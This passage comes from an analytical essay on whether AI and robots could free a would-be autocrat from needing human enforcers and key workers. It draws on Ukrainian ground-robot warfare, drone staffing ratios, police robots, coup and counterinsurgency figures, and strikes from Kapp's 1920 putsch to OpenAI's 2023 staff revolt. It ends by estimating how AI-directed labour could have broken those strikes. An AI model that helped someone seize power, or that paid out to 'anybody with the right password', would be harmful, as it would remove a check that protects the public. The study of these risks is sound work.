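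The most experienced combat unit is NC13, part of Ukraine's Third Army Corps. Tucha (2026) reports in *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit* that it carried out more than 60 assaults and special operations with robots in nine months. One of its robots had earlier defended a position for 45 days with a machine gun. The unit's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, says that destroying a dugout used to take up to eight people, and that he now sends two robots loaded with explosives. The unit says it has saved 6,000 lives, but this counts all the soldiers it did not have to send, most of whom would presumably have survived.

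In early November, Russian Telegram channels reported a much larger attack near the town of Lyman, which they said Russian forces had repelled. Defense Express' *Russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* relays their count of 28 robots, 20 carrying grenade launchers or anti-tank weapons and eight carrying explosives. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, agrees that Russian drones won, but thinks the defeat will matter little because Ukraine is building tens of thousands of ground robots.

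Soldiers still have to follow when a robot assault succeeds. *The Winner is Not the One Who Invented the Technology* (Liuksikov, 2025) includes Zinkevych's account of an attack in which robots captured the defenders and infantry occupied the position within 15 minutes, without firing a shot. In another interview, dev.ua's *50% of our unit's fighters are former SZChshnyky*, he said machines could take over up to 80% of an infantryman's tasks but could not replace him completely, because an army holds territory only where its infantry is present. His corps wants to replace about a third of its frontline troops by the end of 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*.

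### How long the robots last

Robots near the city of Kupiansk now last three or four missions, down from 12 to 15, according to a commander in Mukhina (2026), *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"*. If robots everywhere lasted only three or four missions, November's missions would have used up between 8,000 and 10,600 of them, compared with 2,100 to 2,600 at the older rate. Losses vary a great deal between units. Bidochko cites one brigade that was losing two to five robots a day in late 2025, whereas officers in another told Korshak, in *Your Questions About UGVs, a.k.a Ground Robots*, that losing even one was a big deal and didn't happen every week.

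Commanders accept losing many robots if this spares soldiers. Bidochko describes a man trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Six robots sent to fetch him were destroyed, and the seventh brought him back after a 64-kilometre journey.

Russia's losses are harder to establish. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, forcing Russia to send troops and armoured vehicles on supply runs. However, Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, notes that the Ukrainian General Staff's separate tally since 2022 is only 3,213. The figures may differ because a robot can be hit without being destroyed. If Ukraine is right about the supply runs, an army that has given work to robots may need to return it to people at short notice, which a ruler who had dismissed those people could not do.

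A ruler policing his own cities would lose far fewer robots than an army under constant drone attack, unless part of his army fought back. The war is therefore better evidence of what robots can do under fire than of how many replacements a police state would need.

### Staffing ratios

Korshak visited one of the battalions that run the robots. It had dozens of robots, and he guessed that 200 to 250 people were on duty. If it had 50 robots, that would be four or five people per robot. A single mission involved an operator, two intelligence staff, a mechanic, a driver to bring the robot forward on a trailer, guards for the trailer and at least two commanders. The battalion had more robots than it could staff, and its commander saw no quick solution except machines that needed fewer people.

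RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) likewise concludes that remotely operated robots do not drastically reduce the number of people an army needs. The robots mainly move people out of danger. By Zinkevych's count, a robot with a heavy machine gun does the work of a crew of three or four. If each robot needs four or five people, an army would save no labour. That comparison somewhat understates the labour robots save, because a machine-gun crew also needs drivers, cooks and medics to support it.

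The US Air Force had a similar experience with the Predator and Reaper drones it used over Afghanistan and Iraq. Keeping one patrol in the air around the clock took several aircraft and about 170 people, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges*. A patrol by the larger Global Hawk took about 260 people, some 160 of whom analysed the images. The magazine elsewhere gives roughly 180 people for each Predator or Reaper patrol. At that rate, the 65 patrols the Air Force reached in 2014 would have needed nearly 12,000 people, and each patrol could watch only a small area at a time. In 2020, GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* found that the Air Force was still short of drone pilots and sensor operators.

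AI could remove some of these jobs quickly. If software replaced all 160 Global Hawk analysts, the patrol would still need about 100 people, most of them to fly, launch, maintain and command the aircraft.

Swarms also reduce the number of operators needed. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian troops using software from the company Swarmer needed three people for a three-drone attack that had previously required nine. In a 2021 exercise run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one person supervised more than 100 small drones and ground robots, though a field crew still had to set them up and change their batteries.

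| System | People | What they keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Predator or Reaper | 170–180 | One patrol around the clock |
| Global Hawk | About 260 | One patrol around the clock |
| Ukrainian robot battalion, in Korshak | Perhaps 200–250 | Dozens of ground robots |
| Swarmer's software, Ukraine | 3, down from 9 | Three flying drones in one attack |
| DARPA exercise | 1 supervisor, plus a field crew | More than 100 small machines |

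The last two rows leave out most of the people who maintain and supply the machines, so they are not comparable with the first three. Suppose 50 of a battalion's 250 people each steer one robot, and better software lets each of them supervise ten. The battalion would then need only five operators, but it would still need 205 people in total.

Most systems in Ukraine are not yet close to that. Bidochko writes that each extra drone generally needs another operator, and quotes the head of Ark Robotics, who estimates that no more than 1% of the systems in combat are truly autonomous. Ground robots are harder to automate than aircraft because they have to cross craters, mud and ruins, but some have started to drive themselves on known routes. In late November, a Ukrainian unit reported that a robot had covered almost 20 kilometres with nobody steering (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukrainian troops scan the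 route with a laser, build a 3D map*). Soldiers had scanned the route beforehand, and while AI steered, the crew watched for mines and Russian drones. *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* (Katola, 2026) reports a longer mission, which the system's maker calls the first of its kind in the world.

### From killing to arrest

A ruler needs force for several different tasks, and machines have gone much further with some than with others.

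| Task | What an uncrewed system has done | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Killing at a distance | Drones cause most casualties in Ukraine, by most estimates | Pilots steer most of them and choose most targets |
| Holding ground | An armed robot held a position for 45 days | Soldiers controlled and serviced it |
| Guarding a site | Israel has had remote-controlled guns along the Gaza border since about 2008 | Soldiers in control rooms decide when to fire |
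| Controlling a crowd | Israeli drones dropped tear gas on crowds at the Gaza border in 2018 | Pilots flew the drones, and troops stood behind the fence |
| Searching a home | A robot dog searched a house in Massachusetts in 2024 | State troopers steered it and arrested the man inside |
| Arresting and detaining | Russian soldiers have surrendered to drones and ground robots | Soldiers searched, moved and guarded the prisoners |

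A ruler with automated guards would still need a human reserve that could arrive quickly if the machines failed, even though guarding looks easy to automate because a guard mostly watches and waits. When Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza in October 2023, much of the surveillance and remote-gun system along the border failed within hours, and too few soldiers were nearby to take its place.

In the Massachusetts house search, a robot without an officer beside it searched two floors and found an armed man in the basement, who knocked it over and shot it. The robot spared an officer a very dangerous walk downstairs, but it could not bring the man out. Police later used tear gas and arrested him. Searching every flat in a district would also involve locked doors, cluttered cupboards and frightened families, and no uncrewed system has done that. According to Reuters, Ukraine's robots similarly cannot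 clear a building or a trench the way an infantry team can.

The closest thing to an arrest by robot so far is a soldier surrendering to one. Ukraine's defence minister, quoted by the Lowy Institute, said that more than 100 Russian troops surrendered in a single winter because of uncrewed systems. A surrendering soldier follows the machine because he would probably be killed otherwise, but a striking engineer who sits down on her kitchen floor has to be lifted. Once she is in custody, somebody has to search her, feed her, call a doctor if she falls ill and stop other prisoners from attacking her. Cameras and electronic doors reduce the number of guards a prison needs, but they can't do any of these tasks.

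Automation is therefore most advanced for killing people and least advanced for capturing them alive. This matters for a ruler who still depends on technicians, because he cannot restart the grid by killing the people who know how to run it.

### What police robots do now

Police use robots mainly to watch, carry things and talk to people. In many American cities, drones fly to emergency calls before officers arrive, a practice that Chula Vista, California, began in 2018. Sometimes the video shows that no officer needs to go. Bomb squads have used remote-controlled robots for decades. In 2016, Dallas police used one to kill a gunman with explosives after a long standoff, with officers controlling the robot throughout.

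Patrol robots have saved much less labour. New York's police put a wheeled robot in the Times Square subway station in 2023, and an officer had to accompany it. It could not use the stairs, and the city withdrew it within months.

Chinese police have tried more kinds of machine. In 2024 a spherical robot that could carry a net launcher patrolled with officers in Wenzhou, and in 2025 a humanoid robot walked beside officers in Shenzhen. These patrols are partly advertising for the manufacturers, and the officers still made the arrests. In 2021 Singapore tested a robot that looked for smoking, illegal parking and gatherings that broke Covid rules. It could alert a control room when it detected an offence, but it couldn't make anyone stop.

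Surveillance could reduce the number of enforcers a ruler needs much more than patrol robots do. An AI that identified a strike's organisers overnight might let the ruler arrest 50 people rather than confront 50,000 strikers.

Surveillance may also create work for enforcers, as it seems to have done in the Chinese region of Xinjiang. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted almost 91,000 security jobs advertised there in the year from August 2016, or nearly four for every thousand residents. At the time, the authorities were building one of the densest surveillance systems in the world. Many of the recruits staffed small police stations and checkpoints, where they acted on information from cameras and databases. Today's AI could take over much of the monitoring, but it could also produce far longer lists of suspects, whom officers would still have to visit in person.

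### Few to seize, many to hold

Past coups suggest that a power seizure might need few enforcers. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A battalion usually has several hundred to a thousand soldiers. In Ghana in 1966, roughly 500 or 600 soldiers from an army of about 10,000 overthrew Kwame Nkrumah. The other 9,400 or so had some chance to stop the coup, but most didn't try. Naunihal Singh argues that plotters win by making other units believe that the outcome is settled. A coup therefore needs far fewer soldiers to take part than to stay out of the way.

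Robots could help a small force look like a large one. If each robot needs four or five people, a battalion of 500 could field about 100 robots. That might be enough to surround a palace and a television station, but an officer would still have to persuade the commanders of other units to stay in barracks.

Holding a hostile population takes many more people. In 1995, James Quinlivan of RAND compared past campaigns and found that Britain had used about 20 soldiers and police per thousand residents in Malaya and Northern Ireland. The US Army and Marine Corps adopted 20 per thousand as a minimum in their 2006 counterinsurgency manual. Ordinary policing in many countries takes two to four officers per thousand.

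In a country of 20 million people, three battalions totaling about 2,000 soldiers might seize power. Policing the country at three officers per thousand residents would take 60,000 people, and suppressing a widespread revolt at Quinlivan's ratio of 20 per thousand would take 400,000.

The evidence for the larger figure is weaker than it looks. In 2011, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman examined 171 counterinsurgency campaigns and found no threshold above which a force was large enough to win. Some governments won with far fewer than 20 per thousand, and some lost with more. The ratio also comes from armed revolts, often in places where the population hid the fighters. A ruler facing a frightened, unarmed and divided public might manage with little more than the ordinary police, provided that most people went to work and obeyed everyday laws.

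Machines would reduce the number further, but probably not to a few battalions. If the ruler matched the Third Army Corps' aim and replaced a third of 400,000 enforcers, he would still need about 267,000. If he reached Zinkevych's 80%, he would need 80,000, or 40 times as many as seized the capital, plus the people behind the new machines. Both figures are based on the assumption that tasks convert directly into jobs. This favours the ruler, since an officer who has lost four-fifths of his tasks may still have to be present for the rest. Lee's point about scattered work also applies, since a country has thousands of police stations, prisons, depots and ministries to guard day and night.

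But a ruler doesn't have to control every district at once. He could concentrate his enforcers around the places that keep his machines running and move them from one protest to the next. That works against local unrest but fails if many cities resist in the same week. The number of enforcers he needs therefore depends partly on how many other groups refuse to work.

### Operators, mechanics and officers at the door

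As machines take over more of the violence, their operators gain the power to stop it at once. A remotely controlled robot does nothing once its operator puts down the controller, so the buffer time is minutes. But operators are fairly easy to replace. NC13's course takes people with no robot experience and lasts about a month and a half, so a ruler could train a reserve before trying to seize power. Safer, remote work may also attract people who would refuse to go to the front. About half of the unit's members in late 2025 had earlier left other units without permission, according to dev.ua, and some were glad of a job that didn't send them straight into an assault. Zinkevych also thinks operators could work from distant cities. A ruler could put them all in one guarded building and, as autonomy improved, keep only the most loyal.

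The mechanics' leverage depends on how fast the machines fail. Suppose every robot goes on a mission every other day. If robots lasted three or four missions each, as near Kupiansk, and nobody repaired or replaced them, half the fleet would be gone in about four days. If only one mission in 100 put a robot out of action, half would still be working after four and a half months. Mechanics could therefore stop a robot army almost as fast as its operators could in a civil war, but a ruler of a quiet country patrolled by cameras and drones would have months to replace the mechanics.

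Suppliers mostly have less influence in the short term. Ukraine buys ground robots from more than 200 manufacturers, so a strike at one would hardly matter, although a ruler who relied on a single company would be much more exposed. A ruler can stockpile batteries, fuel and ammunition, but not communications. Many Ukrainian robots depend on Starlink, the satellite network of the American company SpaceX. In 2022 SpaceX's owner, Elon Musk, refused a request to extend coverage to Crimea for a Ukrainian naval attack. An owner abroad can therefore block a robot army's operations even if none of the company's engineers refuses to work.

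As of late 2026, a ruler who wants to search homes, break up a sit-in without a massacre or run a prison still needs tens of thousands of human enforcers. The operators and mechanics cannot do this work. He can lose some enforcers, because a quiet district can go for weeks with hardly any police, but during a general strike it may last only a few hours without them.

Frontline enforcers therefore still hold the main veto for now, while the people who run and repair the machines gain a second one. The main veto would pass to this second group sooner under a ruler who was content to kill from a distance, because he would need few police and many working drones. A ruler who still needs miners, grid operators and fab technicians has to keep them alive and get them to work, so he also needs human police for longer.

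## Case histories: when workers in key posts refused

A few thousand soldiers seized Berlin in March 1920 but could not run it. The Ehrhardt Brigade, a naval volunteer unit that the government was trying to disband, marched in before dawn on 13 March and installed a nationalist official, Wolfgang Kapp, as chancellor. Army commanders refused to fire on the brigade, so the elected ministers fled. The Social Democrats and the trade unions called a general strike.

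Around 12 million people joined the general strike against Kapp. Within two days Berlin had no trams or newspapers and very little gas, water or electricity. Germany had a corps of volunteer technicians to keep essential services running during strikes, but it was far too small to replace a national workforce. Senior officials in the ministries ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused to release money without an authorised signature. By a much-repeated account, Kapp told the brigade's commander to take the cash by force, but the commander refused, saying he was an officer, not a bank robber.

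Kapp gave up on 17 March. It is hard to say how much the strike contributed, because most army commanders had been waiting to see who would win, and by the last day Berlin's security police also wanted him gone. The strike and the officials' refusal gave the commanders good reason to think he would lose.

After bringing down Kapp's government, the strikers stayed out for several more days to demand terms, including a purge of disloyal officers. The restored government promised them a good deal, but they could not make it deliver much. When workers in the Ruhr took up arms, the government sent in troops, who killed more than a thousand of them.

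### A power station in Northern Ireland

A much smaller group brought down a government in Northern Ireland in May 1974. The Ulster Workers' Council, an organisation of Protestant trade unionists, wanted to end a new government in which Protestants and Catholics shared power. Most people went to work on 15 May, the first day of its strike. Loyalist paramilitaries then blocked roads and threatened people who kept working, while workers at Ballylumford, the main power station, cut the electricity supply. Factories began to close within days.

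Probably only a few hundred people ran Ballylumford, a power station central to the 1974 Ulster Workers' Council strike in Northern Ireland. Britain had thousands of soldiers there, but hardly any could operate a power station, and the engineers and managers who might have guided them were unwilling to work alongside troops. The strikers left enough electricity for hospitals and other essentials, which made it easier to keep the strike going for two weeks. On 27 May soldiers took over petrol stations, and the council threatened to stop essential services as well. Brian Faulkner, the head of Northern Ireland's government, resigned the next day.

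Of these cases, this one comes closest to the theoretical picture of a small group whose work nobody else can do. But the electricity workers had armed men on their side. Loyalists killed 39 civilians during those two weeks, most of them with bombs across the border in the Irish Republic. The strike also brought down an elected government, so workers who can block a government will not necessarily use that ability to protect democracy.

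### Iran's oil workers

The Shah of Iran depended on oil for most of his government's income. In October 1978, after months of protests against him, about 37,000 oil workers went on strike. Production fell from nearly six million barrels a day to about 1.5 million within weeks. At the prices of the time, a complete halt to exports cost the state roughly $60 million a day.

In November the Shah appointed a military government, which sent soldiers into the oilfields, arrested strike leaders and threatened other strikers with dismissal. Many workers returned and output partly recovered. They walked out again in December, and by the end of the month exports had stopped and Iranians were queueing for heating fuel. Naval technicians could run only a fraction of the industry. Foreign specialists might have helped, but most left after gunmen killed an American oil executive that month.

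Merchants and clergy gave Iran's striking oil workers money, which helped them hold out longer. Ayatollah Khomeini, the exiled leader of the revolution, then sent a delegation to persuade them to produce enough oil for people at home while still blocking exports. By January 1979 the opposition had more say over the oilfields than the government did.

The Shah left on 16 January. His army was still large and well armed, but conscripts were deserting, and on 11 February its commanders declared it neutral. Bank staff, civil servants and electricity workers had also been on strike, so the oil workers did not bring down the monarchy alone. Like the German strikers, the oil workers had little control over what followed, and the Islamic Republic took over or dissolved the councils they had set up to run their workplaces.

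### OpenAI's staff

The only case from inside an AI company lasted five days and involved hardly any lost work. On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. By the following week, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had voted for the dismissal, also signed.

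Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered jobs to all the staff, so they could have held out more or less indefinitely. The board would have needed many months to hire hundreds of comparable researchers and engineers. A small crew could probably have kept ChatGPT running for a while, but investors and customers were immediately alarmed. On the night of 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a mostly new board.

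The employees also had a great deal of money at stake, because OpenAI was about to let them sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Their threat shows how quickly scarce experts can win when another employer will take them all. But they used their leverage on behalf of the chief executive, whom the board existed partly to restrain. If the head of an AI company tried to seize a state, he might count on similar loyalty, at least from people who believed his account of events.

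### Controllers who were too easy to do without

About 13,000 federal air traffic controllers in the US went on strike on 3 August 1981 for higher pay and a shorter working week. Their refusal seemed almost impossible to override, because aircraft cannot safely fly for long without controllers. President Ronald Reagan gave them 48 hours to return. Around 1,300 did, and he dismissed more than 11,000 others.

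The government had prepared a plan that cut flights at the busiest airports by about half. Some 3,000 supervisors, 2,000 controllers who had not joined the strike and 900 military controllers handled the remaining flights. They were about a third of the usual workforce, yet airlines were soon flying roughly three-quarters of their normal schedule. The pilots kept flying. Courts fined the union and froze its money, and that autumn it lost its legal right to represent controllers.

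The system was adequate again in less than a day, but it took most of a decade to return to normal because training enough new controllers took years. The strikers seem to have counted on the longer time. A would-be autocrat would go by the shorter one, as Reagan did, and could cut civilian flights much further.

### Venezuela's oil workers

The Venezuelan strike is a useful comparison because it closely resembled the Iranian one but failed. In December 2002 managers and staff of the state oil company, PDVSA, stopped work to force President Hugo Chávez to resign or hold early elections. The country's main business federation and its largest union confederation had called the strike. Tanker crews anchored their ships, and oil production dropped from about three million barrels a day to a few hundred thousand. In the first three months of 2003 the economy was more than 25 percent smaller than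 a year earlier.

Chávez stayed in power. He imported petrol and food, and restarted the wells and refineries with soldiers, retired staff, foreign crews and the employees who had kept working. The strike faded out in early February, after two months. He dismissed about 18,000 people, nearly half the company's workforce, and output recovered to perhaps 2.5 million barrels a day by the spring. The loss of expertise probably harmed the company for years, but that did not help the strikers.

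Chávez had two advantages that the Shah lacked. He had removed disloyal officers after a failed coup in April 2002, so the army stayed with him. He also had millions of supporters, including many of PDVSA's manual workers, whereas managers and office staff formed the core of the strike. By January the strikers were losing allies, as many shops and private firms reopened because they could not afford to stay closed. In Iran, by contrast, each week of the strike had left the Shah with fewer people willing to work for him.

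### Myanmar's public employees

After Myanmar's army seized power on 1 February 2021, doctors at government hospitals were among the first to refuse to work. Teachers, railway workers, bank staff and clerks followed. By some estimates, about 400,000 of roughly a million public employees took part. Trains stopped, most state hospitals could treat only a few patients, and people queued for days to withdraw cash.

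The army evicted railway workers from state housing, arrested doctors and suspended more than 125,000 teachers. Soldiers and police killed over a thousand people in the first seven months. A few thousand soldiers and police deserted, far too few to break the army. Poverty drove some strikers back to their posts, while others stayed out for years or joined the armed resistance.

The generals survived mainly because they could do without most of the strikers' work. The army has its own hospitals, schools and businesses. Much of its foreign currency came from offshore gas, which foreign companies kept producing and selling. The railways and hospitals never fully recovered, so replacement time was very long, but the rulers accepted the resulting misery. The outage rule counts only what the ruler needs, so closing the schools did not count as an outage.

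The refusal still helped stop the army from establishing normal government, and many of the workers who walked out went on to staff clinics, schools and offices in areas outside the army's control. A refusal of this kind can leave a ruler in power but with a smaller and poorer state.

### Coal, oil and stockpiles

The political theorist Timothy Mitchell argues in *Carbon Democracy* (2011) that some fuels give workers more power than others. In the late nineteenth century, industrial countries came to depend on coal that moved along a few narrow routes from pit to railway to dock. Miners worked underground in small groups with little supervision, which helped them organise. If miners, railwaymen and dockers stopped work together, they could cut off a whole country's energy supply. Mitchell thinks this power did much to win the vote, pensions and other rights for ordinary people.

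Mitchell argues that the switch from coal to oil weakened workers' power to cut off energy supplies. Oil comes to the surface under its own pressure or with pumps, so it needs fewer workers, and they work above ground where managers can watch them. Pipelines replace railway crews. Tankers can change course at sea, so a stoppage in one country matters less when buyers can turn to another. He also argues that American planners encouraged Western Europe to switch to oil after 1945 partly to reduce the influence of its coal miners.

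Historians of oil workers, including Kaveh Ehsani and Peyman Jafari, object that accounts like this understate those workers' power. For example, pipelines and tankers helped Iran's foreign customers find other oil, but they did not help the Shah, who needed income from Iranian oil. Others point out that coal did not guarantee democracy. Imperial Germany and tsarist Russia had large coalfields and powerful monarchs, while New Zealand and Norway had early mass suffrage without depending on a large mining workforce. Europe also moved to oil for the simpler reason that it became cheap.

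Two British miners' strikes suggest that stocks matter as much as the type of fuel. In January 1972 the miners stopped work when power stations had limited supplies and pickets could block deliveries. Blackouts began within about five weeks, and the miners won a large pay rise. In March 1984 most of them struck again, this time against pit closures. The government had spent years building up coal at power stations. It also burned more oil, and miners in Nottinghamshire kept working. The strike lasted almost a year without causing widespread power cuts, and the miners lost. The fuel and the skills were much the same in both strikes, but by 1984 power stations could keep running for many months rather than weeks.

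Mitchell's argument is stronger as a claim about networks than about fuels. Workers gain power where supplies have to pass through a few places and nobody has stored much beyond them. An electricity grid is similar to the coal network in this way because it can store only a small part of what it carries, though a ruler can add batteries, much as the British government stockpiled coal.

### How often refusal works

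Individual cases can't show how much each factor matters on average. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compiled 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, nearly all of which aimed to topple a regime, end an occupation or secede. Campaigns that were mainly nonviolent succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 26% for violent ones. Among 94 nonviolent campaigns with enough data, the paper found that large-scale defections by the security forces made success 46 times more likely.

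That figure multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), not the probability. If partial successes are ignored, a campaign with a 10% chance of success would have about an 84% chance if the security forces defected, and one with a 50% chance would have about 98%. The estimate comes from a model with nine explanatory factors and only 94 campaigns, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. In 173 violent campaigns, defections had no statistically significant effect.

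Stephan and Chenoweth warn that their data do not show what happened first, so some soldiers may have deserted because the regime was already falling. They also found large-scale defections in only 52% of successful nonviolent campaigns. In the rest, the security forces mostly went on obeying, though some may have done so without enthusiasm. Gates, Dahl and Nygård (2016), in *Standing Idly by during the Revolution*, also count standing by and ignoring orders to repress as defection. They too find that defection substantially improves a nonviolent campaign's chances.

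Gates and colleagues found that nonviolent tactics are much more likely than violent ones to make soldiers defect. But when Stephan and Chenoweth tested this on 267 campaigns, the difference was not statistically significant.

Failed campaigns are also easier to overlook. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, reanalysed a later book by Chenoweth and Stephan that used the same collection of campaigns. He argues that a failed uprising is more likely to be recorded if it was bloody, so the data probably omit many nonviolent failures. Adding one such failure to a sample of 134 campaigns usually made the advantage of nonviolence statistically insignificant. He cites a search of South American history that found 13 missing campaigns. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded.

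Dworschak did not test the finding about defections, which may hold up better. A protest that soldiers crushed in its first week is a failure without defections, so adding more such cases to the data would strengthen the link between defections and success. Only failures missing from the data in which many soldiers had defected would weaken it.

Research on organised labour supports the same conclusion as the cases from Germany and Iran. In *Striking it Free?*, Butcher, Gray and Mitchell (2017) find that civil resistance campaigns are more likely to succeed in the short term, and less likely to fail, when national trade unions take part. Larger campaigns also succeed more often, but size has no robust association with the risk of failure. They suggest that unions help because they combine people the state depends on with local ties and a national structure that help a campaign survive repression.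 Under the outage rule, unions may therefore lengthen hold-out time in a way that a large crowd does not.

In *Who Revolts?* (2019), Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig collected data on the social make-up of opposition movements worldwide from 1900 to 2006. Movements dominated by industrial workers were more likely to lead to democracy, a result that held up under a range of checks. The evidence for middle-class movements was mixed. Protests dominated by peasants rarely led to democratic reform, according to a summary of the research from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, perhaps because peasants lacked either the power to change the regime or the motivation to make it democratic.

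None of this research looks separately at people in key posts. A national union includes shop assistants as well as power-station operators, and a movement led by factory workers may win because of its size rather than the posts its members hold. *Pillars of Protest*, a report from Norway's development agency, Norad, argues that broad coalitions have more leverage because their members work in several sectors the regime needs. Broad coalitions are also more likely to include people with social ties to the elite, which makes defections more likely.

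Unions can also matter after a ruler falls. In *Organizations, Resistance, and Democracy*, Pinckney, Butcher and Braithwaite (2022) studied resistance movements in Africa from 1990 to 2015. Countries tended to be more democratic two to three years later if unions, religious bodies and professional associations had taken part, especially long-established ones that were independent of the state and of opposition parties. In Burkina Faso, unions were central to overturning a coup by the presidential guard in 2015. But in the same week as the strike, regular army units stronger than the guard marched on the capital.

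### Weaker unions today

Most of these successes are old, and unions in rich countries have since lost much of the strength that made those successes possible. In the United States, union membership among private-sector workers has fallen from about 35% in the mid-twentieth century to under 6%. *Labor Unions Are Not the “Bulwark of Democracy”* (Ahlquist and Ntounias, 2026) examined 11 cases since 2000 in which elected governments weakened democracy. It found that existing unions were not key players in the resistance in any of them, and that in Poland unions became a core part of the coalition supporting the government.

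Ahlquist and Ntounias suggest that many unions now depend on legal privileges won when labour was stronger. A government can take those privileges away, which gives union leaders a reason to accommodate it. But the 11 cases were gradual, and in an executive coup there may never be a single moment when everyone can see that it is time to stop work. Ahlquist and Ntounias accept that even a small union in a key industry might have disproportionate power in a sudden crisis.

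In December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. Ahlquist and Ntounias credit the country's more militant union confederation with mobilising a general strike within hours and helping to turn back the attempt. The strike can have done little economic damage before parliament voted against martial law, about two and a half hours after Yoon announced it. Crowds had gathered outside, and soldiers showed little willingness to stop the vote. The unions' threat mattered more as a sign to Yoon of the disruption he would face over the following week.

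### The seven cases compared

The times in the table are rough judgements.

| Case | Buffer time | Replacement time | Hold-out time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1920 | A day or two | Longer than the putsch lasted | More than a week | Putsch collapsed in under a week |
| Northern Ireland, 1974 | Days | More than two weeks | At least two weeks | Government fell |
| Iran, 1978–79 | Weeks for income, about two months for fuel at home | More than three months | Over three months, with a partial return in November | Monarchy fell |
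| OpenAI, 2023 | Probably weeks for the service, hours for investors' confidence | Many months | Indefinite, with jobs at Microsoft | Chief executive reinstated |
| US controllers, 1981 | Minutes to hours | Under a day for a reduced service | Long for most, but irrelevant after the first days | Strikers dismissed |
| Venezuela, 2002–03 | Days for exports, weeks for petrol | About two months for partial output | About two months | Strikers dismissed |
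| Myanmar, from 2021 | Days for banks, years for schools | Years for many services | Months for some, years for others | Army stayed in power |

Strikes did not always succeed when their effects were felt quickly. The US air traffic controllers' strike had the most immediate effect of these strikes, but it failed because a third of the workforce could run a reduced service. The Iranian oil workers' strike took far longer to have an effect, but nobody could replace the strikers before the Shah ran out of money and support. In Venezuela, replacing the oil workers took about as long as the government could hold out, and Chávez was able to withstand two very bad months.

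The successful strikers also had someone to protect or pay them. Merchants funded the Iranians, paramilitaries protected the Ulster strikers, and Microsoft promised jobs to OpenAI's staff. Where the state could call on soldiers, their attitude mattered at least as much as the strikers' skill. German commanders waited, and the Shah's army collapsed. The British army was loyal to the government but lacked the skills to replace the power workers and had little wish to fight Ulster loyalists. In Venezuela and Myanmar the soldiers obeyed, and in the United States some of them did the strikers' jobs.

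I chose these seven cases partly for contrast, and all of them are famous, so the four successes don't show how often refusal works. Historians write more about strikes that toppled a government than about strikes that police quickly broke up. An opposite bias hides some successes, because a plotter who expects officials and power workers to refuse may never try, and an employer may settle early, as Samsung did in 2026. Neither leaves a strike for historians to study.

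The cases also differ from an AI-enabled seizure in what the refusers wanted. The controllers wanted better pay and hours, and OpenAI's staff wanted their chief executive back. Only the German and Burmese strikers were resisting people who had just taken power by force. Both strikes had wide public support, but the German one succeeded within days and the Burmese one failed.

### If the rulers had had AI

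AI would have helped most in Northern Ireland. The British government had plenty of disciplined people there who did not know how to run a power station, the gap AI-directed labour is meant to fill. If the power supply had a one-day buffer before it failed and the strikers could hold out for 14 days, the outage would have lasted 13 days without replacements. If an AI could have guided army engineers to an adequate service within five days of the start of the strike, the outage would have lasted four days, and Northern Ireland's government might well have survived. That assumes the AI had the absent engineers' tacit knowledge of the plant.

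In Iran and Venezuela, the same help would have had to reach wells, pipelines, refineries and ports spread over long distances. AI could probably have shortened the two months Chávez needed. It would also have reduced the later harm from dismissing 18,000 experienced people. Reagan and Chávez both accepted years of worse service to break a strike, and a ruler who expected AI to make up for the lost experience would find that choice much more attractive.

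In the 2023 OpenAI dispute, automation would have strengthened whichever side controlled the models and the computers they ran on. If AI systems had been doing most of the research, the board could have lost several hundred employees and carried on. So could a chief executive whose staff had turned against him.

Kapp's main problem was people's refusal to work for him rather than a lack of expertise. AI could have written his decrees and kept his accounts, but it could not have driven the trams or stoked the boilers without machines to do the physical work. The central bank's officials knew how to pay him but refused because he had no authority to ask. An AI system that followed the law would also have refused, but one that obeyed anybody with the right password would have paid his soldiers immediately.

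Technical advice would not have saved the Shah once his conscripts had started going home. A few working refineries could have given him time to offer concessions or find tougher commanders. But he would still have needed several hundred thousand soldiers to follow orders, and in February 1979 their generals no longer believed they would.
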